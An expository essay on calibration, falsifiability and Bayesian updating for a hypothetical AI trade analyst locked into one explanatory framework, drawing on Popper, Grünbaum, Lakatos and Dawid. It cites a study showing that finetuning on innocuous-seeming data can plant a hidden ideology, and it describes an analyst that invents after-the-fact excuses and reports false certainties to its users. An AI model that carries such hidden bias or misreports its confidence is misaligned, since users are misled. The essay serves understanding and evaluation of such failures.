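# Can an AI with one fixed explanatory framework stay calibrated and falsifiable?

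## What it means for an AI to reason from one framework

An explanatory framework is a general theory that a person or a machine uses to interpret every case in some field. The idea that economic interest explains what governments do is a framework, and so is the Freudian idea that repressed wishes explain what people do. Most human analysts use several frameworks and switch between them, and their choice affects what they find in the same facts. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the 1962 American blockade of Cuba in three ways: as the calculated move of a single rational state, as the product of large organisations with their own constraints, and as the outcome of politics among officials.

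An AI's builders or users may give it only one explanatory framework. Its conclusions may then stop being falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show them to be wrong. The AI may also lose its calibration, which is the agreement between the probabilities it states and how often its claims prove true. If it is calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% probability should prove true. An AI can have either fault without the other, although people often treat both as general closed-mindedness.

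Suppose a shipping company runs an AI analyst that explains every government decision by economic interest. On the first of each month, the analyst estimates the probability that a certain government will impose a new trade restriction, such as a tariff or an import ban, that month. At the end of the month, when the outcome is public, the analyst writes a paragraph explaining it, always in terms of who stood to gain or lose money. People can easily mistake a good forecasting record for evidence that these explanations are correct.

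### How an AI comes to hold a framework

An AI may have learned its framework in training. Developers often adapt a language model by finetuning it, which means training it further on a small set of example answers. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) finetuned one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. The two copies still diverged on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, none of which the examples had covered. A framework learned this way can affect answers on subjects well outside the training examples, and the developer may not know the model has it.

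Training can also limit a model's outlook by leaving material out. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters, from historical text with a cutoff of 1913. An analyst built on it would have to explain a modern tariff with ideas that were in print before the First World War. It would have fewer theories to draw on, but still more than one, because writers of that period disagreed about trade.

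A user can instead assign the framework in a prompt, for example by telling the model to explain everything by economic interest. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, and deleting the instruction removes the framework. It is uncertain how deeply such an instruction changes the model's reasoning. When Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, they reproduced most of the finetuned models' shift on economics questions, but the right-leaning examples reproduced little of the shift on other subjects. A prompt that began "You are an economist whose analytical framework emphasizes market efficiency" strongly changed the tone of the answers but changed their underlying ideology less coherently. A prompted analyst might therefore write its monthly paragraph in purely economic terms while its probability still drew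 on what the model had learned about elections and border disputes.

The remaining way is to build the framework in as the only set of hypotheses the system may consider. The analyst is then a program that divides all its belief among a list of possible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a learner that is certain a coin's chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6. If it starts undecided between the two, a single head lowers its belief in 0.4 from 50% to 40%. Twenty heads in a row would make it more than 99.9% sure of 0.6. A coin with heads on both sides would explain that run far better, but the list doesn't include such a coin. The learner updates correctly after every toss but can never conclude that the coin always lands heads. Similarly, if the trade analyst's list contains only economic motives, such as protecting steel jobs or raising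 revenue, it can learn which of them best fits the evidence but never that the motive was military.

When a framework is built into a system as an explicit list, an outsider can read the list to see what the framework excludes. A language model has no such list, whether its framework came from training or from a prompt, so the only way to find out how firmly it sticks to the framework is to give it contrary evidence and see how it responds.

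### Strong commitment and fixed commitment

Firmness comes in degrees, but one of them differs in kind from the rest. To see why takes a little arithmetic with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in. Call the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence its prior, and the probability afterwards its posterior. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence observed. For a hypothesis H with one rival R, the rule is:

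posterior of H = (likelihood under H × prior of H) ÷ (likelihood under H × prior of H + likelihood under R × prior of R)

Let H be "economic interest drives this government's trade policy" and let R be "rivalry with its neighbour drives it". One month, after a border clash, the government bans a component that its own factories need, that only the neighbour sells, and that no domestic firm makes. Such a ban would be odd under H, so suppose its likelihood is 0.05 under H and 0.5 under R.

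An analyst with a prior of 0.99 for economic interest computes (0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01), which is 0.0495 ÷ 0.0545, or about 0.91. Such a small drop after one strange month is reasonable if the analyst had good grounds for its 99%. If a second month brings equally awkward evidence, independent of the first, the figure falls to about 0.50, and a third such month lowers it to 0.09. If the analyst instead starts with a prior of 1, the rival's prior is 0, so the second term in the denominator vanishes and the result is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1. The result is still 1 after a hundred such months.

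A fixed framework is one that no evidence can make less probable, which means it has a prior of 1. A prior slightly below 1 is a strong commitment, but enough contrary evidence can still overturn it. If an analyst gives economic interest a prior of 0.99, three months of contrary evidence are enough to bring it below 10%. At 0.999999, seven months are enough, and at 1 no amount is. The two-coin learner has a fixed framework in this sense because it gives its two hypotheses a combined probability of 1, although evidence can still change how it divides that probability between them.

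Many philosophers of probability think a reasoner should never get into this position. They defend a norm called regularity, which requires any logically consistent claim to have a probability above zero. According to Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dennis Lindley named it "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known difficulty with the norm. If someone spreads belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1, the exact value 0.5 has probability zero, yet nothing seems wrong with that person's beliefs. Some reply that the probability should be infinitely small but above zero. Others replace the norm with a weaker one, that a consistent claim should rank as more probable than a contradiction. Whoever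 is right about the coin, the difficulty does little to excuse the trade analyst. It arises because a continuum of rivals must share a total probability of 1, whereas there are only a few serious theories of why governments restrict trade, and each could easily have a percent or two.

Certainty is a problem when an analyst is sure of a theory before seeing the evidence it will use the theory to interpret. Certainty about an observation is different. Once a government has announced a ban, an analyst that gives "there was no ban" a probability of zero has learned from the announcement.

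A strong commitment can also behave like a fixed one. The calculation above used a likelihood of 0.05 for the ban under economic interest. Suppose the analyst sees the ban, decides that some well-connected importer must have profited from the shortage, and therefore raises the likelihood to 0.5. Both hypotheses now predict the ban equally well, so the posterior stays at 0.99. The importer is an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that connects the framework to the case, and such a person may really have existed. But an analyst that finds one every time is in effect using a prior of 1, even if its stated prior is 0.99.

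### How to score the monthly forecasts

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that two analysts make the same yes-or-no prediction if one gives a restriction a probability of 0.55 and the other gives it 0.95. Scoring has to account for the large difference in their confidence.

Calibration is the most familiar standard. The analyst is well calibrated if a restriction followed in about 30% of the months when it gave a probability close to 30%, and if its other forecasts match the observed frequencies in the same way. Dawid cites a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler that found experienced weather forecasters well calibrated on the whole. He adds that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, because a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would also be well calibrated.

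That forecaster lacks resolution, which is how well the probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. A forecaster with good resolution gives higher chances of rain before wet days than before dry ones. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the restriction comes and 0.36 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

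Because the gap is squared, an analyst that believes the chance is 0.6 gets its best expected score by saying 0.6. With plain differences it would do better to say 1, and the record would not show its uncertainty. Statisticians call a score "proper" if it rewards honest probabilities in this way. Calibration alone is not a proper score. Seidenfeld (1985) argues in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that, over a short run, it gives a forecaster an incentive to hedge by reporting the dependable frequency of some large class of cases instead of an opinion about the case at hand.

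When a forecaster uses only a limited number of distinct probabilities, the Brier score splits exactly into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The forecasts are first grouped by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself, so it depends only on the events, not on the forecaster. *The Brier score and its decomposition* (Kolassa, 2025) gives an example with 64 forecasts and 30 events, in which a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.061 and an uncertainty of 0.249 produce a score of 0.199, allowing for rounding.

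For the trade analyst, suppose there were 20 restrictions in 100 months. Twelve came in the 20 months when a surge of cheap imports was hurting a large domestic industry, and the other 8 came in the remaining 80 months. Three analysts might have forecast these months as follows.

| Analyst | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
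| Base-rate | 20% every month | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Measured | 60% in import-surge months, 10% in others | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Overconfident | 95% in import-surge months, 5% in others | 0.0265 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.1465 |

The overconfident analyst greatly overestimates how much it knows, but it still scores better than the perfectly calibrated base-rate analyst. Knowing which months were dangerous improved its score more than exaggerating the risk hurt it. A single Brier score would not show these two effects separately.

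The score would also be hard to interpret without the base rate. If the government had imposed restrictions in only 5 of 100 months, an analyst that forecast 5% every month would get a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but requires no insight. For that reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares language models with a constant forecast of this kind. ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, makes a related correction. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), its official measure since March 2026 adjusts the Brier score for the difficulty of each question and converts the result to an index where higher is better and 100 is perfect.

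### Refutable theories and calibrated numbers

None of these scores applies to the paragraph that the analyst writes at the end of the month, where the relevant standard is falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observations in advance, so that an observation could show it to be wrong. Popper (1957) writes in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* that a good theory "forbids certain things to happen". A claim can be falsifiable whether or not it is true: "this government never restricts trade in an election year" is falsifiable, and perhaps false. One counterexample logically refutes a universal claim, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that one is never enough in practice, because the observation may itself be mistaken. A 60% chance of a restriction is compatible with any outcome, so the analyst has to state beforehand which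 run of outcomes it would accept as a refutation. It might agree to drop the 60% figure if the next 20 import surges bring three restrictions or fewer, which would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of happening if the figure were right and the months independent.

The base-rate analyst is calibrated, but its explanations are not falsifiable. Each month it forecasts a 20% chance of a restriction. When a restriction comes, it writes that domestic producers wanted protection and got their way. When none comes, it writes that exporters feared retaliation and got theirs. Its forecasts could prove wrong, for instance if restrictions became twice as common, but no event could count against its account of the causes, because it has an economic winner ready for either outcome. Removing that account would also leave every probability unchanged. If the analyst copied the 60% and 10% of its measured colleague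 but kept explaining outcomes the same way, its forecasts would gain resolution, but its explanations still wouldn't rule out any outcome.

Suppose the overconfident analyst committed in advance to the theory that this government restricts trade mainly to shield large industries from import surges, so restrictions should be several times as common in surge months as in others. The prediction could easily have failed, and a rate of 20% in both kinds of month would have put the theory in serious trouble. The rates were 60% and 10%, so the theory passed a real test. Yet when the analyst said 95%, it was right only 60% of the time, and anyone who bet on its figures would have lost a good deal of money. A user with access to the record could correct for this by reading each 95% as 60% and each 5% as 10%, which Dawid describes as a common suggestion for poorly calibrated forecasters. Adjusting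 the base-rate analyst's numbers cannot fix its explanations, because the numbers were already right.

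## When an explanatory framework can no longer be refuted

The analyst who can name an economic winner for every outcome closely resembles Alfred Adler, whom Karl Popper worked for in Vienna in 1919. Adler, who ran guidance clinics for working-class children, explained human conduct by feelings of inferiority and the struggle to overcome them. Popper recalls telling him about a case that did not seem to fit this theory at all. Adler explained it by inferiority without having seen the child, and when Popper asked how he could be so sure, he cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

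Popper objected that Adler was counting his own interpretations as evidence. Adler had counted each of the thousand earlier cases as support because he could interpret it using his theory, and he then used those cases to justify interpreting the next one the same way. Popper gives the example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both suffered from feelings of inferiority. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory can explain both men just as easily, the first by repression and the second by sublimation, the redirection of a forbidden impulse into something admirable. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory couldn't explain. He came to see this as a flaw in the theories, though their admirers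 considered it the best argument for them.

Popper contrasted such frameworks with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that starlight bends as it passes the Sun. Astronomers could photograph the stars around the Sun during an eclipse, photograph the same stars at night, and compare their positions. If the positions had definitely not shifted, the theory would have been refuted.

### Popper's complaint in likelihoods

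Bayes' rule makes the complaint more exact. How much an observation supports a theory over a rival depends on the ratio of their likelihoods. If an Adlerian is asked beforehand which of Popper's two acts a certain troubled man will commit, and the theory gives no guidance, the Adlerian should assign each act a probability of 0.5, as would someone who has never heard of Adler. Whatever the man then does, the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, so the odds on Adler's theory stay the same, however many such cases are observed.

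Adler's feeling of confirmation can be explained by a mistake about probability. Once the drowning has happened, inferiority seems to have made it very likely, say 0.9. If there had been a rescue instead, inferiority would have seemed to make that very likely too. But the man cannot do both, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 1, not 1.8. Someone who makes this mistake thinks the theory gave whatever happened a probability of 0.9, compared with the ignorant person's 0.5, and so multiplies the theory's odds by 1.8 in every case. Ten cases multiply the odds by more than 350, although the theory has predicted nothing.

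A theory that assigns equal probability to each outcome can still gain support relative to a rival whose confident prediction was wrong. If the rival had given the rescue a probability of only 0.1, a rescue would favour the Adlerian's 0.5 by five to one. That gain would come entirely from the rival's error, and the Adlerian would still predict no better than a person with no theory.

### Whether Freud's theory was irrefutable

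In 1974 Popper still held that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers", a remark Adolf Grünbaum quotes in *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation* (1989). Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thought the clinical evidence for psychoanalysis was remarkably weak, but he thought Popper was wrong to call it unfalsifiable.

Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, sets out Grünbaum's reply to Popper. Popper had made a claim about every consequence of Freud's theory but supported it with a single invented example that did not come from Freud's writings. A psychological theory that can explain both a murder and a rescue is not obviously at fault, since people do commit murders and attempt rescues. The explanations are too easy only if the theorist may invent the initial conditions, declaring one man repressed and the other sublimated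 with no evidence except what each man did. Grünbaum asked whether Freud's theory permits such invention much more freely than physics does, and Popper had given no argument that it does.

Grünbaum also drew predictions from Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality is a necessary cause of paranoia. If the claim is true, male paranoia should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens, and it should have been rarer in ancient societies that condoned homosexuality. Freud himself sometimes revised his views. In 1897 he abandoned his hypothesis that childhood sexual abuse caused hysteria in adults, partly because it implied a preposterously high number of abusers.

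A case from 1915 partly supports each side. A young woman seemed to be paranoid but showed no sign of the homosexual attachment that Freud's theory required. Freud wrote that either the theory must go or her lawyer was right and her persecution was real, so he himself stated a finding that could falsify the theory. At a second interview, however, the woman mentioned an elderly superior at work who reminded her of her mother, and Freud concluded that the attachment was there after all. He had not said beforehand how little evidence of an attachment would be enough to save the theory.

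People who call a theory unfalsifiable may mean that its logical structure rules nothing out, or that its supporters refuse to accept anything as a refutation. Von Eckardt traces this distinction to a 1959 paper by Kennedy. Grünbaum rejected the first complaint about Freud but accepted much of the second, at least about Freud's followers. According to a University of Pittsburgh (2006) account of one of his talks, he also saw a tension in Popper's position, because if nothing could refute psychoanalysis, its defenders would not have needed the ad hoc hypotheses that Popper accused them of using.

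Sass (1998) finds Grünbaum's picture one-sided. He allows that the link between paranoia and homosexuality may yield refutable predictions, but says many of Freud's other claims clearly do not. That seems right, and it suggests judging falsifiability claim by claim, since a large framework contains both testable and untestable claims. A claim deserves no credit merely for being testable. In Simply Charly's interview *Testing Freud* (2010), Grünbaum points out that "the moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable too, and says that what matters is how well the evidence supports a theory.

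### Why no theory faces the evidence alone

Grünbaum's prediction about paranoia follows from Freud's theory only if a weaker taboo leads to less repression and psychiatrists keep diagnosing paranoia by the same standard. If the rate of paranoia stayed level, a Freudian could blame either assumption and keep the theory.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists always test a group of hypotheses together, so when a prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument in 1951 to all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. Philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes it as a problem of credit assignment, in which someone has to decide after a failure how much to blame the central theory and how much to blame its auxiliary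 hypotheses.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used a version of the thesis against Popper. He argued that the most admired scientific theories forbid nothing on their own, because they carry an unstated condition that no other factor is interfering. Nobody can use Newton's law of gravitation to predict where a planet will be tonight without listing the bodies pulling on it. The claim that economic interest explains what governments do is much further from a prediction. To get one, the trade analyst has to add who would gain from a tariff, which of them has influence at the ministry, and whether the officials have understood their own import figures.

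When an observation conflicts with a theory, a defender can always say that some auxiliary assumption must be false, but may be unable to find a believable one to put in its place. Von Eckardt explains how Grünbaum separated two claims that are often grouped under Duhem's name. The first is that no hypothesis is ever tested in isolation. The second, much stronger claim is that for every awkward observation, some set of replacement assumptions would keep the hypothesis true and also explain the observation. Grünbaum argued that nobody had established the second claim, except in trivial senses that no one would dispute.

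*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that scientists can measure how well an auxiliary hypothesis has stood up to tests, just as they can for a theory, and use the result to decide what to revise. For example, if the ministry's import figures have passed three audits, the analyst cannot reasonably blame them for a failed forecast.

Popper knew that a theory can always be rescued from refutation somehow, but he held that the rescue lowers its scientific status. His example was Marxism. Marx had made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and they failed. His followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree, which in Popper's view made the theory irrefutable. But rescues differ greatly in how much they lower a theory's status, and one astronomer used the same rescue twice with opposite results.

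### An unseen planet, twice

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that it did not follow the path Newton's theory predicted. Newton's law might have failed at such distances, but Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England assumed instead that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and each calculated where it would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, observing from Berlin, found Neptune within 1° of Le Verrier's position and 10° of Adams's, according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024). A planet placed at random along the zodiac would fall within 1° of a given point about once in 180 times. The hypothesis of an extra planet explained Uranus's path within Newton's theory, and it also made a prediction that would have counted against it if Galle had found no planet there.

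Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly forward, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 he found that the known planets could not account for 38 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The American astronomer Simon Newcomb refined the figure to about 43 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or a swarm of small bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. When a country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun in 1859, Le Verrier announced that the planet existed, and it was named Vulcan.

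Others soon reported seeing Vulcan too. Eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 went partly to look for it, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), but nobody ever produced credible evidence. Gershman notes that Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan existed. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a planet with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass could not have produced the anomaly. Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people could have seen a planet that massive since antiquity.

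Some astronomers preferred to alter Newton's law. Asaph Hall showed that if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, Mercury's orbit would turn by the missing 43 arcseconds a century. The proposal was testable, since the same exponent would turn the Earth's orbit by about 10 arcseconds a century. But Hall had chosen the number to fit Mercury. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right advance with no number to adjust. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) says the anomaly led to "fundamentally new physics rather than a planet".

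Le Verrier's two rescues were almost identical in form. In each, he kept Newton's law, denied that the list of planets was complete, and calculated what was missing. Vulcan was a reasonable hypothesis in 1859, thirteen years after the discovery of Neptune. Nobody could have told the good rescue from the bad one by the form of the argument alone. Astronomers had to look for both planets, and they found Neptune but not Vulcan.

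### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos described scientists as working in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around it. When a prediction fails, they keep the core and change the belt. Popper would have been suspicious of this, but Lakatos thought it normal and often wise, because a young theory would never develop if scientists abandoned it at the first anomaly.

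Lakatos judged a research programme by where its changes led. He called it progressive if the changes predicted new facts and some of the predictions succeeded, and degenerating if they only caught up with facts others had already found. The prediction of Neptune was progress for Newton's programme, and the prediction of Vulcan would have been too if astronomers had found the planet. After decades of failed searches, suggestions that Vulcan might be a little smaller or hidden in the Sun's glare explained only why nobody had found it.

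Late nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether, but experiments by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley seemed to contradict this theory. The physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the ether has electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce the Michelson–Morley result. Their proposal looked suspect from the start, and Gershman quotes Popper's complaint that it "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

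Lakatos's standard sets no deadline for abandoning a research programme. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard therefore never requires anyone to give one up. Newton's defenders had an unexplained anomaly for 56 years. Whether they were stubborn for all of that time or only for the last twenty years depends on how plausible each auxiliary hypothesis was before it failed and how well a rival theory would have done, both of which can be quantified.

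### How Bayes' rule divides the blame

Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, uses an analysis that the philosopher Michael Strevens published in 2001. Suppose the trade analyst's core theory, that economic interest drives this government's trade policy, has a probability of 0.9. The auxiliary hypothesis, that steelmakers have the most influence at the ministry, has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the core theory is true. If both are true, the ministry will not let the steel tariff lapse during a surge of cheap imports. If at least one is false, the chance of a lapse is 0.5. The tariff then lapses during a surge.

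| Core theory | Auxiliary | Probability before | Chance of a lapse | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

The last column comes from multiplying the two before it and dividing by their total, 0.23. The core drops from 0.9 to 0.78 and the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.13. Both lose, but the auxiliary loses far more because it began with less support. Strevens's formula gives the core's new probability directly, where *a* is the probability of the auxiliary if the core is true:

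posterior of core = prior of core × (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* × prior of core)

Here that is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 0.46, or 0.78 again. The formula holds only if the observation affects the core solely by ruling out the combination of core and auxiliary. The table meets this condition because a lapse is equally likely in the other three rows.

If the auxiliary is much firmer, because the analyst has seen the ministry's appointment diaries and is 95% sure of the steelmakers' influence, the same lapse lowers the core's probability to 0.31. Roughly the same thing happened to Newton's law. While astronomers had barely searched the sky near the Sun, "there is no planet inside Mercury's orbit" was a weak auxiliary, and they could reasonably put most of the blame for the 43 arcseconds on it. Each eclipse expedition that found no such planet strengthened the auxiliary and shifted more of the blame to Newton's law.

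An analyst can also keep changing the excuse. After the steel tariff, it decides that carmakers are the lobby that counts, and then that grain exporters are, much as human experts find a new reason for each failed forecast. Each new auxiliary assumption starts with a probability of 0.6, and each time the government does what the theory and the assumption together rule out. If the core theory is true, this can happen only when the assumption is false, so the probability of a failure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the core is false, the probability is 0.5. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds on the core by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and three failures lower them from 9:1 to 3.6:1, then 1.44:1, then 0.58:1. Although no single failure refutes the framework, and each excuse may be reasonable when the analyst makes it, the core is more likely false than true after three failures, and eight would push its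 probability below 1%.

Gershman mainly concludes that people who keep a theory after a failed prediction are not necessarily engaging in motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. A reasoner with a strong prior and weak auxiliaries should keep the theory. He adds a condition that makes theories even harder to refute. Suppose the analyst expects that, if steelmakers are not the dominant lobby, whatever replaces that assumption will fully explain the lapse. The chance of a lapse in the table's second row then rises from 0.5 to 1, and the core's probability falls only to 0.88. If the auxiliary had started at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the core's probability would not have fallen at all. Gershman argues that human theories of everyday life often work like this, because people expect causes to be few and reliable. Four-year-olds who see a cause work only some of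 the time infer that something hidden is blocking it. He leaves open whether people really are rational in this way.

However, the analyst can use that 1 only if, before the tariff lapsed, all the replacements it took seriously predicted a lapse. If it had split its belief evenly between lobbies that wanted the tariff gone and lobbies that wanted it kept, the correct figure is 0.5, and the probability of the core falls to 0.78 as before. An analyst that chooses a lobby after the event and then assigns a 1 repeats Adler's mistake.

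### A core held with certainty

If the core has a prior of 1, no evidence can lower it, and the last two rows of the table no longer apply. When the tariff lapses, only the auxiliary can be at fault, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0. The same happens with the carmakers and the grain exporters.

Certainty about the framework also leads to errors about the facts, because the analyst cannot revise its theory of government and must revise its account of the facts instead. After the first lapse, an analyst that began at 0.9 would still see a 13% chance that the steelmakers were as powerful as it had thought. The analyst with the fixed framework is certain that they were not, and it will tell the shipping company so. If the government actually let the tariff lapse to please an ally, the company now has a false belief about the steel lobby and may plan its freight contracts around it.

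This analyst still makes refutable predictions. It forecast that the ministry would keep the tariff, and the ministry didn't. It can also refute its own auxiliary assumptions, and does so too readily. But it cannot count any of these failures against economic interest as an explanation. The obstacle is its prior, not the theory's content. In Kennedy's terms, the problem is the supporter's attitude rather than the logical structure of the theory. A second reader who gives the same theory a probability of 0.9 can multiply its odds by 0.4 for each of the same three failures and conclude that it is probably false.

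That outside judge must not share the certainty, which rules out another copy of the same analyst. It must also know how probable each auxiliary was before the outcome, so it helps to record the auxiliaries in advance. It judges much better when it can compare the core with a specific rival theory. In the example, "the core is false" gives a lapse a probability of only 0.5, because it does not specify what drives trade policy instead. If a rival theory had given each of the three events a probability of 0.9, each event would have shifted the odds toward the rival by 4.5 to one, or about 91 to one in all. Physicists had no such rival to Newton's theory until 1915.

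Even a well-equipped judge cannot test a framework as loose as Popper thought Adler's was, because no outcome would make it more or less probable.

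## Why good calibration does not show that a framework is right

An AI analyst can be perfectly calibrated while reasoning from a false theory, or from no theory at all. Its monthly probabilities are easier to check than its explanations, so a user who finds the probabilities well calibrated may wrongly conclude that the framework behind them is sound.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

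Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster must be certain that it will turn out to be calibrated. A forecaster is coherent if nobody could combine bets it considers fair into a sure loss for it. Dawid's forecaster starts with a probability distribution over everything that might happen, and each day it uses all it has seen so far to forecast an event for the next day. Someone else chooses which days to check, using any rule that relies only on information available at the time of each forecast. If the set of chosen days grows without limit, the forecaster must give probability 1 to its average forecast on those days converging with the proportion of them on which the event happened. For example, the rule could select every day with a forecast close to 30%, and the forecaster would be certain that the event will happen on close to 30% of those days in the long run.

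The proof depends on the forecaster expecting its errors to average zero. When it forecasts 0.3, it expects the outcome to exceed the forecast by 0.7 with probability 0.3 and to fall short by 0.3 with probability 0.7. The past doesn't help it guess the sign of the error, because the forecast already takes the past into account. To show that the errors cancel out, Dawid divides the error on the *n*th chosen day by *n* and adds up the results. The variance of a single error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum is at most 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, however long the record. Because its variance is bounded, the sum converges to a finite value with probability 1, which is possible only if the plain average of the errors shrinks to zero. The argument would fail if the checker could choose days after seeing the outcomes, since they could then select only the dry ones.

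All these probabilities are the forecaster's own. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent and so, by the theorem, is certain of a perfect record. Similarly, a coherent trade analyst with a fixed economic framework expects to be calibrated, and would expect this just as confidently if its framework were astrology.

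A bad record can't reduce this certainty. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts were too cold. But the forecaster has to regard the days as tosses of a fair coin that happened to come up heads 80% of the time. It may have raised its forecasts after earlier warm days, but once it has settled on a forecast, its record gives it no reason to raise that forecast further.

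Dawid was uneasy about his own result because miscalibration is common, yet a coherent forecaster must give it a probability of zero. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, some form of which he found compelling, and he wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence was "shaken". He saw no such problem with a statistical system for diagnosing patients, because its users trust it only while it seems to work and would modify or discard it if its predictions conflicted with reality. He thought people should treat their own beliefs as tentatively, although this is incoherent and he could not guarantee that it would improve their forecasts. Like the users of the diagnostic system, the shipping company is in an easier position, because it can doubt the analyst even if the analyst cannot doubt itself.

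Kadane was less troubled. He pointed out that nobody could write down a complete distribution over all future evidence, and that no finite record strictly contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. Belot (2013) shares the unease, arguing in *Bayesian Orgulity* that such theorems commit Bayesians to a sort of arrogance.

Dawid had left open whether some prior distribution might avoid the conflict by being calibrated whatever happened. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes described, for any forecaster, a world in which the real chance of each event depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or less, the real chance is 50 percentage points higher, so a forecast of 30% means a real chance of 80%. If the forecast is above 50%, the real chance is 100% minus the forecast, so a forecast of 70% means a real chance of 30%. The forecast never equals the real chance, so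 the forecaster is miscalibrated at every probability it keeps using. The real world is unlikely to work this way, but the example shows that no prior can guarantee calibration by itself.

Whether a coherent forecaster is in fact calibrated therefore depends on the world. If its hypotheses include the true process and its prior does not exclude that process, its forecasts will normally approach the true chances and be calibrated. Dawid concludes that an apparent failure of calibration discredits the whole model. But good calibration does not vindicate the model in the same way.

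### Two calibrated analysts

Suppose the government restricts trade in half of all months, and each month repeats the last with probability 0.8, so restrictions come in runs that average five months. One analyst's framework treats each month's policy as the result of a contest between economic interests, independent of the month before, and always forecasts a 50% chance of restriction. A second analyst has noticed the runs and forecasts 80% after a month with a restriction and 20% after a month without one. A third has also noticed the runs but is overconfident, and forecasts 100% and 0%.

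| Analyst | Forecast after a restriction | Forecast after no restriction | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent months | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Runs | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Certain runs | 100% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Only the third analyst would fail a calibration test. The first two are equally well calibrated. Restrictions follow half of the first analyst's 50% forecasts, and they follow 80% of the second analyst's 80% forecasts and 20% of its 20% forecasts. Yet the first analyst has a false theory of how the government behaves, and its forecasts don't help the shipping company decide when to reroute cargo.

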